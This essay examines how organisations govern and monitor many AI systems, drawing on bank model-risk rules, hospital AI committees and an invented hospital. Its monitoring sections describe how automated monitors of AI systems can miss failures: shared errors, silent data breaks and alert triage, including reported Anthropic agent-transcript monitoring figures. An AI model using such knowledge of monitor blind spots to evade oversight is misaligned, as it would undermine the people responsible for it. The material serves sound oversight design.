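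In a footnote to their guidance, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing fast, but keep other AI models in scope. A bank has to rely on its general risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. For example, the guidance covers an AI model that scores card payments for fraud, but not an agent that reads the score and freezes the account. It only partly covers the risk that arises between the two. A bank can still put both in one inventory, and would be wise to. The consultancy KPMG reports that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

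Britain has no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023) applies its principles to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology. Its definition of a model also allows for non-numerical output, so a language model that sorts customers' complaints into categories could fall within it.

### Duke Health's version

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, runs a similar process, called ABCDS Oversight, for the algorithms that help its clinicians make decisions. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases with checkpoints. In the development phase, staff test a model on past records. A silent evaluation follows, like the silent deployments at Stanford. A model that fails a checkpoint goes no further. Duke had 52 models under this process when its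 designers published their account, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

The checkpoints serve much the same purpose as a bank's validation and approval. A body that takes 52 models through the same checkpoints is also well placed to notice that several depend on one laboratory feed. But a checkpoint examines one model at a time, so somebody has to look for shared inputs separately. Bank supervisors have explicitly instructed banks to do this since 2011.

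Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, cite Duke's process as a practical model for other hospitals, though several of them work at Duke, so the endorsement is not independent. They recommend that a hospital give its AI committee a charter, a register of models, risk levels and a checkpoint at each stage from design to monitoring. They also suggest performance reviews 30 and 90 days after a tool goes live, then every quarter. *AEGIS*, which proposes software for monitoring medical AI that changes after approval, classes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and finds no specified method for detecting drift. Its developers were promoting an alternative, but the criticism is fair, because a model can start to fail the day after a quarterly review and go unnoticed for nearly three months.

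### What tiers do to the workload

In the invented hospital, a central body could save review time by sorting the 40 systems into tiers. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 4 high-risk systems gets 20 hours of review a month (roughly the half-day a week discussed earlier), each of the 12 medium-risk systems gets 5 hours, and each of the 24 low-risk systems gets 1 hour. The total is 80 + 60 + 24 = 164 hours a month, or about one full-time post. Reviewing all 40 as closely as the sepsis alert would take 800 hours a month, or about five posts.

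In the same calculation, if an organisation has one reviewer and no tiers, and she divides her 164 hours equally, each system gets 4.1 hours. The sepsis alert then gets about a fifth of the attention it needs, while the minutes tool, the invoice sorter and the other low-risk systems together take up 98 hours, or 60 percent of her time. Most hospitals could find one post more easily than five, so their realistic alternative to tiers is probably this thin, equal coverage.

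The saving depends on putting each system in the correct tier. If the committee mistakenly puts the sepsis alert in the low tier, the alert gets one hour of review a month instead of 20, and the reviewer is unlikely to discover the error in that hour. For this reason, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to check the tiering method from time to time, as well as the tier of each model.

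### Committees that are far from the work

A central committee has authority over systems that its members may never have seen in use. Zai, Adibuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *The HALO Model*, report that hospital AI often comes from analytic teams with few ties to the clinicians who will rely on it. Compliance staff often cannot check a model's safety or fairness once it is in use.

Cary and colleagues think nurses are the group committees most often overlook. The US National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI calls for oversight teams of clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and patient representatives, but does not explicitly mention nurses. Yet nurses enter much of the data the models use, and they are often the last people to consider a recommendation before someone acts on it. A committee without a nurse might approve an alert that tends to fire during the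 change of shift, when nobody is free to answer it.

Both papers make arguments but do not test them. Zai and colleagues propose a framework without measuring its effects, and Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few comparative studies show how much nurses' involvement in design improves a tool. Still, the problem they describe matches Stanford's experience with its hospice screen.

One reply is to put nurses on the committee and give them protected time to serve, as Cary and colleagues suggest. That would help, but one nurse cannot know every ward. The bank rules answer the objection more thoroughly because they split the job between business units and central staff. Under SR 11-7, a model's owner sits in the business unit and is ultimately accountable for its use and performance. Central staff organise independent validation and can restrict the model's use, and internal auditors check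 that both sides follow the policy.

A hospital could copy this arrangement. The lead clinician on the wards that use the sepsis alert would own it, collect nurses' complaints about it and have the power to switch it off. The central team would set its tier, the minimum set of measurements and the date of the next review, and could suspend it too. The hospital would need a rule about who decides if the owner and the central team disagreed about turning the alert back on. For a high-risk system, the independent party seems the safer choice. The lead clinician would be the previous section's local overseer working under central rules, so the two views conflict less than they first appear to. They still compete for staff time, because a nurse can't watch the alert while completing a form for the committee.

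### Queues for approval

Central approval can also be slow. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation of AI in the English National Health Service, found that some governance meetings were so rare that projects had to wait for official sign-off. The trusts, the organisations that run the hospitals, each had their own procedures and templates, and many were unwilling or unable to process another trust's forms. Staff working across a network of trusts therefore had to do more work to get the same tools approved.

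This evidence supports both sides. The delays came from committees, but some of the extra work came from having too many separate committees, and a common form would have reduced it. The evaluators also saw a way to avoid the wait, since approval came faster in one case when a trust's clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to assess the hazard documents on the spot.

Slow approval delays a tool's benefits and can also discourage staff from registering it. An administrator who can set up a referral-letter agent in an afternoon has little reason to tell a committee that next meets in two months, and an unregistered system is never assigned a tier. A strict procedure can therefore leave the central body knowing less about the hospital's AI systems than a lenient one would.

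Tiers can shorten the queue if they also determine who has to attend a meeting. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance lets a bank do little more with models it considers immaterial than identify them, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that could make them material. The invented hospital could let staff register a low-risk tool on a one-page form and start using it the same day, unless the form showed the tool handled patient data or sent its output to another system. Its committee could then spend its meetings on the 4 high-risk systems and the harder cases among the 12 in the middle. The 2026 guidance also lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring in the meantime.

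### Low-risk systems that feed high-risk ones

The question about where the output goes matters because a tier based on a system's own task can be badly wrong. Suppose one of the hospital's 24 low-risk tools reads scanned laboratory reports from other hospitals and enters the results in the patient's record. It looks like clerical software and gets an hour of review a month. When the tool fails to read a report, the blood test is missing from the record. The sepsis alert, which treats a missing result much like a normal one, then gives a sick patient a reassuring score. Reviewing the two systems separately could miss this problem, because the scanning tool would show only a small number of unread pages and the sepsis alert would appear to be working as designed.

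The Prudential Regulation Authority addresses part of this problem in SS1/23. It expects banks to record connected data sources in the inventory and to reflect the added complexity in the model's tier. If someone adjusts a model whose output feeds another, the bank has to assess the effect on the second model and tell its owner. A material adjustment goes through independent validation for both models.

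A hospital could go further and give every system at least the tier of any system it feeds. The scanning tool would then need 20 hours of review a month instead of 1, raising the hospital's total from 164 to 183 hours. If 8 of the 24 low-risk tools fed high-risk systems, the total would be 316 hours, nearly double the original. In a hospital where most systems read from and write to the same patient record, a strict version of the rule could eliminate the saving by pushing almost everything into the top tier.

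It would take less time to review the connection more closely and leave the rest of the tool in its low tier. Two extra hours a month for each of the 8 tools would bring the total to 180 hours. For the scanning tool, a reviewer could spend those hours comparing a sample of scanned reports with what reached the sepsis alert. This works only if the dangerous errors pass through a connection that somebody has identified, so the first few months would mostly be spent tracing where each system's outputs go.

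Even with every connection on the list, the committee has no standard way to add the risks together. The consultancy Guidehouse notes that SR 11-7 required bank managers to report aggregate model risk to the board but prescribed no method for calculating it. A committee can easily count 40 satisfactory reviews and report that the portfolio is satisfactory, but that count does not cover shared data or interactions between systems. The committee would learn more from a rehearsal in which members suppose the laboratory changes a test next Monday and use the inventory to name every affected system, its owner, and the person who would telephone that owner.

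## The view that software should watch the systems and call people when needed

A committee might rehearse a change of laboratory test once a year, but the laboratory can change a test on any day without telling anyone. Supporters of automated monitoring want software to detect the effects, because AI systems run all the time and produce more than any staff could read. Suppose the invented hospital has 500 inpatients and its sepsis alert rescores each of them every 15 minutes. The alert produces 48,000 scores a day. A nurse who spent ten seconds on each would need 133 hours to read one day's scores, and the hospital has 39 other systems. Software can record every score and compare this week's with last month's, which leaves people free to deal with the exceptions.

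Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that supervising AI one decision at a time has become "a comforting fiction". He wants one AI system to monitor another, while people set the thresholds, decide which problems should reach them and answer for failures. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells governance software, and he gives examples such as flash crashes in financial markets but no measurements. Rao, Keller and colleagues, who have less to gain, summarise 87 papers and three workshops held by the American standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). One challenge they list is expanding human checks as fast as organisations roll systems out, but they leave open how much of the checking software should do. A single organisation may have many thousands of agents to oversee. According to Mint's *AI's role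 in building AI surging?*, the AI developer Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that about 30,000 agents were at work at once on one internal platform, though these are not single-task systems.

### From an indicator to a decision

To monitor the sepsis alert, staff choose indicators, such as the share of patients with no recent blood test, the average score, the number of alerts per 100 patients, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, and the share of confirmed sepsis cases that the software had flagged. They record each one for a few months to get a baseline. Every week, the monitoring software compares the new figure with the baseline and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap that large. If the probability is below a threshold that staff set in advance, the software alerts a named person.

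The person called has to find out what happened. A jump in the number of patients with no blood test could mean a broken connection to the laboratory, a shortage of staff to draw blood, or a new policy of testing less. Depending on the cause, she might warn the wards, have the model retrained, switch it off, or ask engineers to repair the connection.

Organisations often neglect to set a baseline before monitoring begins and to plan what happens after the software detects a problem. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had set baselines, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. Stanford's written monitoring plans name who must act. A poor baseline is harder to notice than a missing response plan, because if the sepsis alert was already missing cases during the baseline months, the software will treat those misses as normal.

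### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

The software can calculate the first three of these indicators the same day, because they need only the input data and the model's scores. But these indicators don't measure whether the scores are right. If the hospital admits more elderly patients in January, the input data will change, but the model may handle those patients as well as it handled everyone else. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same.

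Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. Here *x* stands for the inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and *y* for the outcome, such as whether the patient has sepsis.

- In covariate shift, the mix of inputs *p(x)* changes, but the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. A change in the age of a hospital's patients is an example.
- In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as influenza does in winter, but patients who have it look the same as before.
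- In concept drift, *p(y | x)* itself changes. New treatment guidelines can have this effect, because patients with the same symptoms now fare differently.

A monitor that checks only inputs will miss pure concept drift, since the inputs have not changed. To detect it, the hospital needs the true outcomes, or labels, which often arrive late or never. If a model predicts readmission within 90 days, the hospital can't have all the labels for this week's patients until three months from now. Some labels are missing because nobody ordered the test that would have settled the diagnosis. A system's success can also distort its labels. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

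Hospitals can use substitutes for the real outcome. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days instead of 90. The 30-day figure is available two months sooner, but its relationship to the real outcome can also drift.

Clinicians can also label a sample of cases by hand, but this is slow. A hospital would need about 400 labelled cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 85 percent, with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real fall. If clinicians label 25 cases a week, that takes 16 weeks. Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing the number by choosing the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain, but they consider label-efficient testing underexplored.

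### Monitoring as a hypothesis test

Their main proposal is to treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests with known error rates. One test checks whether the data have changed. Its starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the data before and after deployment come from the same distribution, *p₀ = p₁*. Another checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than the hospital can accept. If *M₀* is its performance before deployment, *M₁* its performance now and *τ* the largest acceptable fall, the null hypothesis is *M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ*. The hospital acts only if the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough. It can instead test *M₁* against a fixed minimum, such as one set by a regulator.

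Tests have an advantage over a clinician's impression that a chart looks odd, because the hospital knows in advance how often each test will raise a false alarm. It can also work out how likely the test is to catch a drop in performance of a given size. But a result below the alarm level does not prove that the model is fine, because the sample may have been too small.

An average can hide a serious local failure. If a new scanner handles one patient in ten, and a triage tool's accuracy on those patients falls from 90 to 75 percent, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a further test that marks each prediction as right or wrong and checks whether the pattern of errors across patients has changed. This test can detect a cluster of errors in one group even when the overall score is stable. Finding which group is affected remains an open problem.

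They also consider letting a model update itself continuously as new data arrive. This may not remove the need for drift tests, because the model may learn from random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing. It also still needs frequent labels, and auditors would struggle to work out which version made a particular decision.

Dolin and colleagues support their proposal with statistical theory and don't report a trial in a hospital. The proposal assumes that cases within each period are independent, which an outbreak on one ward would violate. It also excludes generative AI, so a hospital could not use it as it stands for a tool that drafts discharge letters.

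### Five models that check a sixth

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helps a radiologist decide whether to trust a commercial tool's result for the scan in front of her, which a weekly test can't do. The tools it checks detect bleeding in the brain. Suppliers usually keep the workings of such tools secret, so the method uses only the tool's output. Five other models trained for the same task analyse the same scan, and the software counts how many agree with the commercial tool. The radiologist can be more confident in the result if all five agree, but if few do, she sets it aside and reads the scan in the usual way. The method needs no labels while it is running, but training the five models required up to 18,370 labelled scans.

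The researchers tested it on 2,919 head scans from Stanford, 45 percent of which showed a bleed. One tool they monitored was a commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared.

| | All five models agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Product right | 1,479 scans | 848 scans |
| Product wrong | 138 scans | 454 scans |

A hospital that treated every disagreement as an alert would have radiologists recheck 1,302 scans (45 percent of the total) to find 454 errors. The researchers set stricter conditions for an alert, with advice from radiologists. The software raised one only if the product reported a bleed and no more than two of the five models agreed, or if the product reported no bleed and all five disagreed.

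The value of these alerts depended on how common bleeds were. The researchers resampled the scans to imitate settings where 30, 15 or 5 percent of patients have a bleed. When the product had reported a bleed, rechecking the flagged scans improved its accuracy by 4.7, 11 and 38 percent respectively, while false alarms stayed below 1 percent. When it had reported no bleed, the gain was clearly larger than the false-alarm rate only at 30 percent prevalence (3.4 against 1.1 percent). The two were about equal at 15 percent, and at 5 percent the gain was smaller than the false-alarm rate (0.41 against 1.4 percent). This is a problem for emergency departments, because only about 6.5 percent of the emergency scans in a recent Stanford count showed a bleed.

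The gains are also a best case, because the researchers assumed that a radiologist who rechecked a flagged scan would always be right, and they did not measure what radiologists did with the alerts. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the method performed unevenly across sexes, ages and racial groups, probably because some groups were scarce in the training data or differed from it.

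### Two hundred tests a week

The invented hospital tests five indicators for each of its 40 systems every week, which makes 200 tests. If nothing is wrong with any system and each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the hospital gets 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a week on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Real indicators are often related, because one change at the laboratory can move several of them. The average would still be two false alarms a week, but they would tend to arrive in clusters.

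Staff could probably investigate two alarms a week, but most of their investigations would find nothing. If one system drifts every four weeks and the software catches it immediately, staff get eight false alarms for each true one. Daily tests would raise the number of false alarms to 14 a week, and weekly tests on four separate groups of patients would raise it to 8.

The hospital could set a stricter threshold using the Bonferroni correction, a standard method that divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5 percent risk each week, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, and the hospital can expect a false alarm about once every 20 weeks.

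But real drift takes longer to detect with the stricter threshold. Suppose clinicians normally dismiss 20 percent of sepsis alerts, and the weekly figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The laboratory then changes a test, and the average rises to 28 percent.

| | Threshold of 1 percent | Threshold of 0.025 percent |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms across all 200 tests | 2 a week | 1 every 20 weeks |
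| Share of dismissed alerts that triggers an alarm | 29.3 percent | 33.9 percent |
| Chance of detecting this drift in a given week | 37 percent | 7 percent |
| Average time to detect it | 2.7 weeks | 14.4 weeks |

The hospital would have fewer interruptions but nearly three more months of unreliable sepsis alerts. Tests that need labels would also take longer. The earlier example would need about 720 labelled cases instead of 400, and at 25 a week the wait would grow from 16 weeks to 29.

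Combining several weeks of data reduces the delay. A four-week average varies half as much as a single week's figure, so one test a month at the strict threshold would have a 70 percent chance of detecting the rise in dismissals, compared with 25 percent for four separate weekly tests. But a sudden, severe failure might go undetected until the end of the month, so the hospital would want a separate alarm for such failures.

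Dolin and colleagues also point to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false, rather than trying to prevent every false alarm. These methods can detect more real changes when several systems drift at once, but staff have to accept that some investigations will be wasted.

Risk tiers are a simpler remedy. The hospital could keep the 1 percent threshold for the 20 tests on its four high-risk systems and use the strict one for the other 180. It would then expect about one false alarm a month and still detect drift in the sepsis alert quickly. It would detect drift more slowly in the bed-demand forecast and the minutes tool, where a delay does less harm.

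### Deciding what people will not see

Under management by exception, people act only when software raises an alert. A hospital that chooses this arrangement also chooses which outputs nobody will look at. Setting the 1 percent threshold and the limits on disagreement between models is therefore a decision about patient safety, and a data scientist should not make it alone.

The hospital also needs a rule for what the monitoring software does when nobody answers its call. If the person responsible for the sepsis alert is asleep, the software could leave the alert running or switch it off. Leaving it on may give doctors bad scores, while switching it off leaves the wards without a warning they have come to expect. The hospital could reasonably switch off the invoice sorter by default, but it would need a second person on call for the sepsis alert. Experiments on operators offer evidence about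 how well people respond after a long time with nothing to do.

Too many alerts can damage the monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. If busy nurses stop recording why they dismissed a sepsis alert, the hospital loses one of its five indicators.

Another layer of software can sort the alerts before people see them. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. That is about one in 2,000, which makes the workload manageable, but the reported figures do not include how many of the rest a person would have wanted to see.

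### Blind spots in the monitoring

Monitoring software can also fail without anyone noticing. If its data connection breaks, a badly designed monitor raises no alarms and the dashboard stays green. Engineers can guard against this by having the monitor regularly report that it is receiving data. They can also plant known errors, such as an old scan of an obvious bleed labelled as clear, and count how many the monitor catches.

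Errors that the monitor and the system share are harder to deal with. In Fang and colleagues' test, the product made 592 errors, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of them, or 23 percent. If each model had independently missed half of the product's errors, all five would have missed only about 3 percent of them. The five had different designs, but they were trained on the same public collection of scans, and some bleeds are faint enough for any of them to miss. The study's counts imply that 117 of the 138 shared errors were real bleeds that the product and all five models missed.

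Kazim's condition that the monitor be independent of the system it monitors is sensible, but a separate model from a separate team may not be independent enough. A monitor that shares the system's errors can also do more harm than having no monitor. The brief by Fang and colleagues notes that physicians are more likely to use an AI's output when it comes with clear information about its certainty. A radiologist who is told that five models agree a scan is clear may look at it less carefully. The researchers recognise this danger and suggest training the models on artificially generated difficult cases.

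A hospital can estimate how much its monitoring misses by having people check a random sample of the cases that raised no alert. If clinicians check 300 of these cases and find no errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the error rate among them is below 1 percent. This takes 12 weeks at 25 checks a week, and the same labels can be used in the accuracy tests. So even a hospital that relies mainly on software needs people to read some cases that raised no alert.

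Software also can't detect a problem that nobody chose to measure. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. For example, server delays are easy to log, but it's harder to find out whether a flagged patient received better care. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If managers judged a ward by its share of dismissed sepsis alerts, nurses could improve the figure by accepting alerts they thought were wrong.

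Indicators are also hard to standardise. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who said that inconsistent ways of calculating metrics prevented their organisation from building a common monitoring platform. Even with a common platform, someone who knows the ward would have to interpret the results, as with Stanford's hospice screen.

Supporters can fairly reply that the usual alternative to monitoring software is an occasional check, not a careful expert who reads everything. Dolin and colleagues warn that by the time clinicians notice a decline, patients may already have come to harm. A monitor that catches a new scanner's effects within three weeks is better than an annual review, even if it misses the faintest bleeds.

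Running five checking models for each of the four high-risk systems would still add 20 models to the hospital's portfolio of 40. Each would need labelled training data, and a new scanner could make the checking models less accurate at the same time as the tool they check. The 2026 brief argues that hospitals should not carry this burden alone, and that policymakers should consider requiring suppliers to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. It adds that an independent body may have to oversee the arrangement, because suppliers are reluctant to reveal how their models work.

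## The view that an organisation should run fewer systems

Those 20 checking models would leave the invented hospital with 60 systems to oversee. People who favour running fewer systems think organisations are too quick to solve problems by adding more. They think the number of systems is part of the problem, and that somebody should manage it as a finance director manages headcount.

Each system takes staff time for as long as it runs. Somebody has to renew the contract, test the supplier's updates, train new users and check the outputs. When a hospital replaces its record software, engineers have to reconnect and retest every tool that reads from it. A tool that nobody opens any more may still have access to patient records.

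Many systems seem to bring little benefit. In a survey by S&P Global (2025), 46 percent of companies reported that generative AI had not had a strong positive impact on any single business objective, while 19 percent reported a strong impact on most of their objectives. Companies were also scrapping 46 percent of their proof-of-concept projects before production. The survey probably misses some benefits, because a small tool that saves a clerk an hour a week would hardly affect answers about company objectives. But an hour a week is also a small benefit compared with the cost of upkeep.

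### How the number of pairs grows

Systems can also interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Each of *n* systems can pair with *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

| Systems | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1,770 |
| 40 | 780 |
| 28 | 378 |
| 20 | 190 |

By halving its portfolio from 40 systems to 20, the hospital would remove 590 of its 780 possible pairs, or 76 percent.

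This argument is a good reason to be cautious about adding a forty-first system, but a poor guide to which of the 40 to retire. Suppose only 30 of the 780 pairs actually exchange data. The hospital could retire 20 stand-alone tools and still have all 30 connections to oversee. Retiring tools can also save little staff time. If the hospital retired 12 of its 24 low-risk tools, the number of possible pairs would fall by more than half, to 378. But if each low-risk tool takes an hour of review a month, the hospital would save only 12 of its 164 monthly hours, or 7 percent. Retiring one high-risk system would save 20 hours a month, but the hospital is likely to need those systems most.

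### Ways to keep the number down

Unnecessary systems are easiest to avoid before they are bought. Gentilcore, in *Tackling AI sprawl in the modern enterprise*, describes companies with separate AI assistants in their messaging software, email and help desk. He co-founded Glean, a software company with a commercial interest in the subject, but the pattern is familiar. A purchasing department can ask whether an existing system already does the job, and make the department that wants a new one explain why the old one won't do. This works less well for features that suppliers switch on in software the hospital already has, because nothing is purchased. Some duplicates are also worth having, such as the five models that check a scan tool, which are useful because they do the same job as the tool.

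An organisation can reject many more proposed systems than just the duplicates. Virtasant's *J&J, Guardian Life, Webster* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source, reports that Webster Bank put a dozen of 150 AI ideas into use and stopped most of the others before anyone wrote code.

Putting an expiry date on approvals can reduce the number of systems already in use. Most tools keep running until somebody objects, and few people want to object to a colleague's tool. If approval lasts only a year, the tool stops unless its owner asks to keep it and shows that it is still worth the upkeep. With 40 systems, the committee would make three or four of these decisions a month. A referral-letter agent whose maker had changed jobs would lapse. For high-risk systems, the expiry date should lead to a meeting instead of a shutdown, because the hospital could not let its sepsis alert switch off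 when somebody forgot a form.

Staff can also agree before launch when they would retire a system. They might decide to retire a tool if clinicians dismiss more than 80 percent of its flags for three months, or if it loses its owner and nobody else will take it on. Virtasant gives companies similar advice. Agreeing in advance helps because people who have spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue it. Before switching off a system, staff need to check the inventory for other systems that use its output and decide who will do its work by hand.

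In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's AI committee retired a sepsis alert because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes the decision. A yearly expiry date could have come months too late, so the hospital needed a committee that could act when the reason for trusting the alert disappeared.

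The two remaining methods combine systems instead of removing them. On a shared platform, separate tools use the same data connections, logs and access controls. An organisation can also replace several narrow systems with one general model and give it different instructions for each task.

### Johnson & Johnson's cut

The American drug and medical device company Johnson & Johnson encouraged its staff to experiment with generative AI, and they pursued nearly 900 use cases. In April 2025, PYMNTS's *Johnson & Johnson*, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that 15 percent of these use cases produced 80 percent of the value. The company was cutting the rest. If these figures are right, the top 135 or so use cases were worth, on average, about 23 times as much as the others.

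In Chandna's *Gen AI Present and Future*, the company's chief information officer, Jim Swanson, gives an investor his own account. He said a group reviewed the use cases for ethical, regulatory and compliance risks, which also helped the company concentrate on the projects with the highest impact. Much of the work over the previous two years, he said, had been pilots and proofs of concept. Many of the projects the company dropped were therefore probably experiments, which are easier to stop than a system that a ward relies on every night.

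The company was still narrowing its focus a year later. In an April 2026 Reuters report (carried as Newsmax's *J&J*, 2026), Swanson said that AI had halved the time needed to optimise promising drug compounds and had cut the time to prepare a clinical trial report from 700 hours to about 15 minutes. These are the company's own claims about output, and it might have achieved the same results without cutting anything. Judging whether the cut improved oversight would require knowing how many systems the company still runs and how much time people spend checking them.

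### Walmart's merged agents

Walmart reduced the number of AI agents that people use directly but kept most of the agents behind them. In July 2025, it announced four "super agents": Sparky for shoppers, Marty for suppliers and advertisers, one for store staff and one for software developers. These pass requests on to dozens of sub-agents (Tech Brew, 2025). The chief technology officer, Suresh Kumar, wrote in a post that multiple agents can become "overwhelming and confusing" for users even if each is useful (quoted in IT Brew, 2025). The work of overseeing the agents may still have grown, because CX Dive reported that Walmart planned to keep adding sub-agents and that its teams could build small "nano agents" in as little as a week.

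Walmart says on its technology page that the four super agents are still in place, that several agents work behind Sparky, and that other tools are becoming more autonomous. In October 2026, it announced a gateway and terms for AI assistants that shop for customers, in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. The company therefore now also has to deal with agents it does not run.

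Walmart's reported benefits are about sales. In a February 2026 earnings call, the company said that Sparky users placed orders about 35 percent larger than other customers did, according to Digiday's *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others*. Best (2026), in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*, reports that the company's figure was 40 percent by November. People planning a big shop may be more likely to ask for help, which could explain some of the difference. Neither figure comes from comparing the merged arrangement with separate agents.

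### One platform, many uses

Moving the hospital's discharge letters, referral sorting and meeting minutes onto one platform could save its engineers a good deal of work, because they could watch one data connection instead of three and keep all the logs in one place. But each use would still need someone who understands it, because each can go wrong in its own way. A discharge letter can give the wrong dose, an urgent referral can end up in the routine pile, and the minutes can leave out a decision. A ward pharmacist would notice the wrong dose but would never see the minutes.

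An inventory with a single entry for "general model" would also hide differences in quality between uses, like the one Stanford found between its clinic summaries and its nurses' summaries. The hospital should therefore count uses, even if it pays one supplier for all of them. It should also expect more uses over time, because a platform makes each new one cheaper to add.

### What happens when ten tasks depend on one model

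Suppose the hospital replaces ten narrow tools with one general model. It now has one contract and one supplier, but tasks that used to fail separately can fail together. If each of the ten old tools failed independently on 2 percent of days, there would be about 73 tool failures a year, spread over about 67 days. If the general model also fails on 2 percent of days and stops all ten tasks each time, there are still about 73 task failures a year, but they all fall on about seven days. Staff can usually do one tool's work by hand for a day, but they may not be able to do the work of all ten.

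Wrong answers can spread in the same way as breakdowns. An update that makes the model worse at reading abbreviations could cause it to drop a drug from a discharge letter and misfile a referral in the same afternoon.

A general model is also harder to test. A scan tool that reports only whether there is a bleed takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers, so radiologists can test it on scans with a known diagnosis. A general model accepts any text and can produce any text, and good results on letters are weak evidence that it handles referrals well. If each of the ten tasks needs 400 outputs checked, and each check takes two minutes, a full test takes about 133 hours. Ten separate suppliers would also issue updates, so the total testing over a year might be much the same, but with one supplier the hospital would have to do it all at once, whenever that supplier released or withdrew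 a model.

That supplier would also have a strong position when the contract came up for renewal. The hospital could keep a second supplier's model as a fallback, but it would have to test that model on all ten tasks too, which would use up much of what it had saved.

### Measuring shared failure

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that this can lower the overall quality of decisions without any sudden breakdown, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one user alone.

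Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, provide a measure of whether systems fail the same people:

*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

If two hospital tools each misjudge 10 percent of patients, and their errors are unrelated, both should misjudge the same patient in 1 percent of cases. If this happens in 3 percent of cases, *H* is 3. An *H* of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than expected by chance.

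Their experiments are unusually relevant to a single organisation because the models they compared did different jobs. In one set, models used American census data to predict whether a person had work, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The researchers trained the models either on the same records or on separate samples. Sharing the records usually increased *H* but barely changed the models' error rates, so an organisation that tested each model separately could not have detected the difference.

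Sharing a general model gave mixed results. For photographs, models built on a shared general model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For text, the models had the most failures in common when the researchers left the general model unchanged and trained only a small final layer for each task. The researchers used the smaller models of 2022 and did not test a large model that receives only written instructions, which is how a hospital would probably use one today. Using one general model for ten tasks may well concentrate errors on the same patients, but these experiments do not establish that this must happen.

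### How much variety a second supplier adds

Separate models often make the same mistakes, which weakens the case against relying on one shared model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

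Choosing models that generate text differently reduces shared failure somewhat but does not eliminate it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models generate text by measuring how well pairs of their answers compress together. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, among the most different.

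*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) quantifies how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of having many forecasters. By a standard formula, *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For ten agents running on the same model, *ρ* was about 0.68, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across different models, *ρ* was about 0.40, so ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2. Using several suppliers is therefore better than using one, but it falls far short of providing ten independent forecasters.

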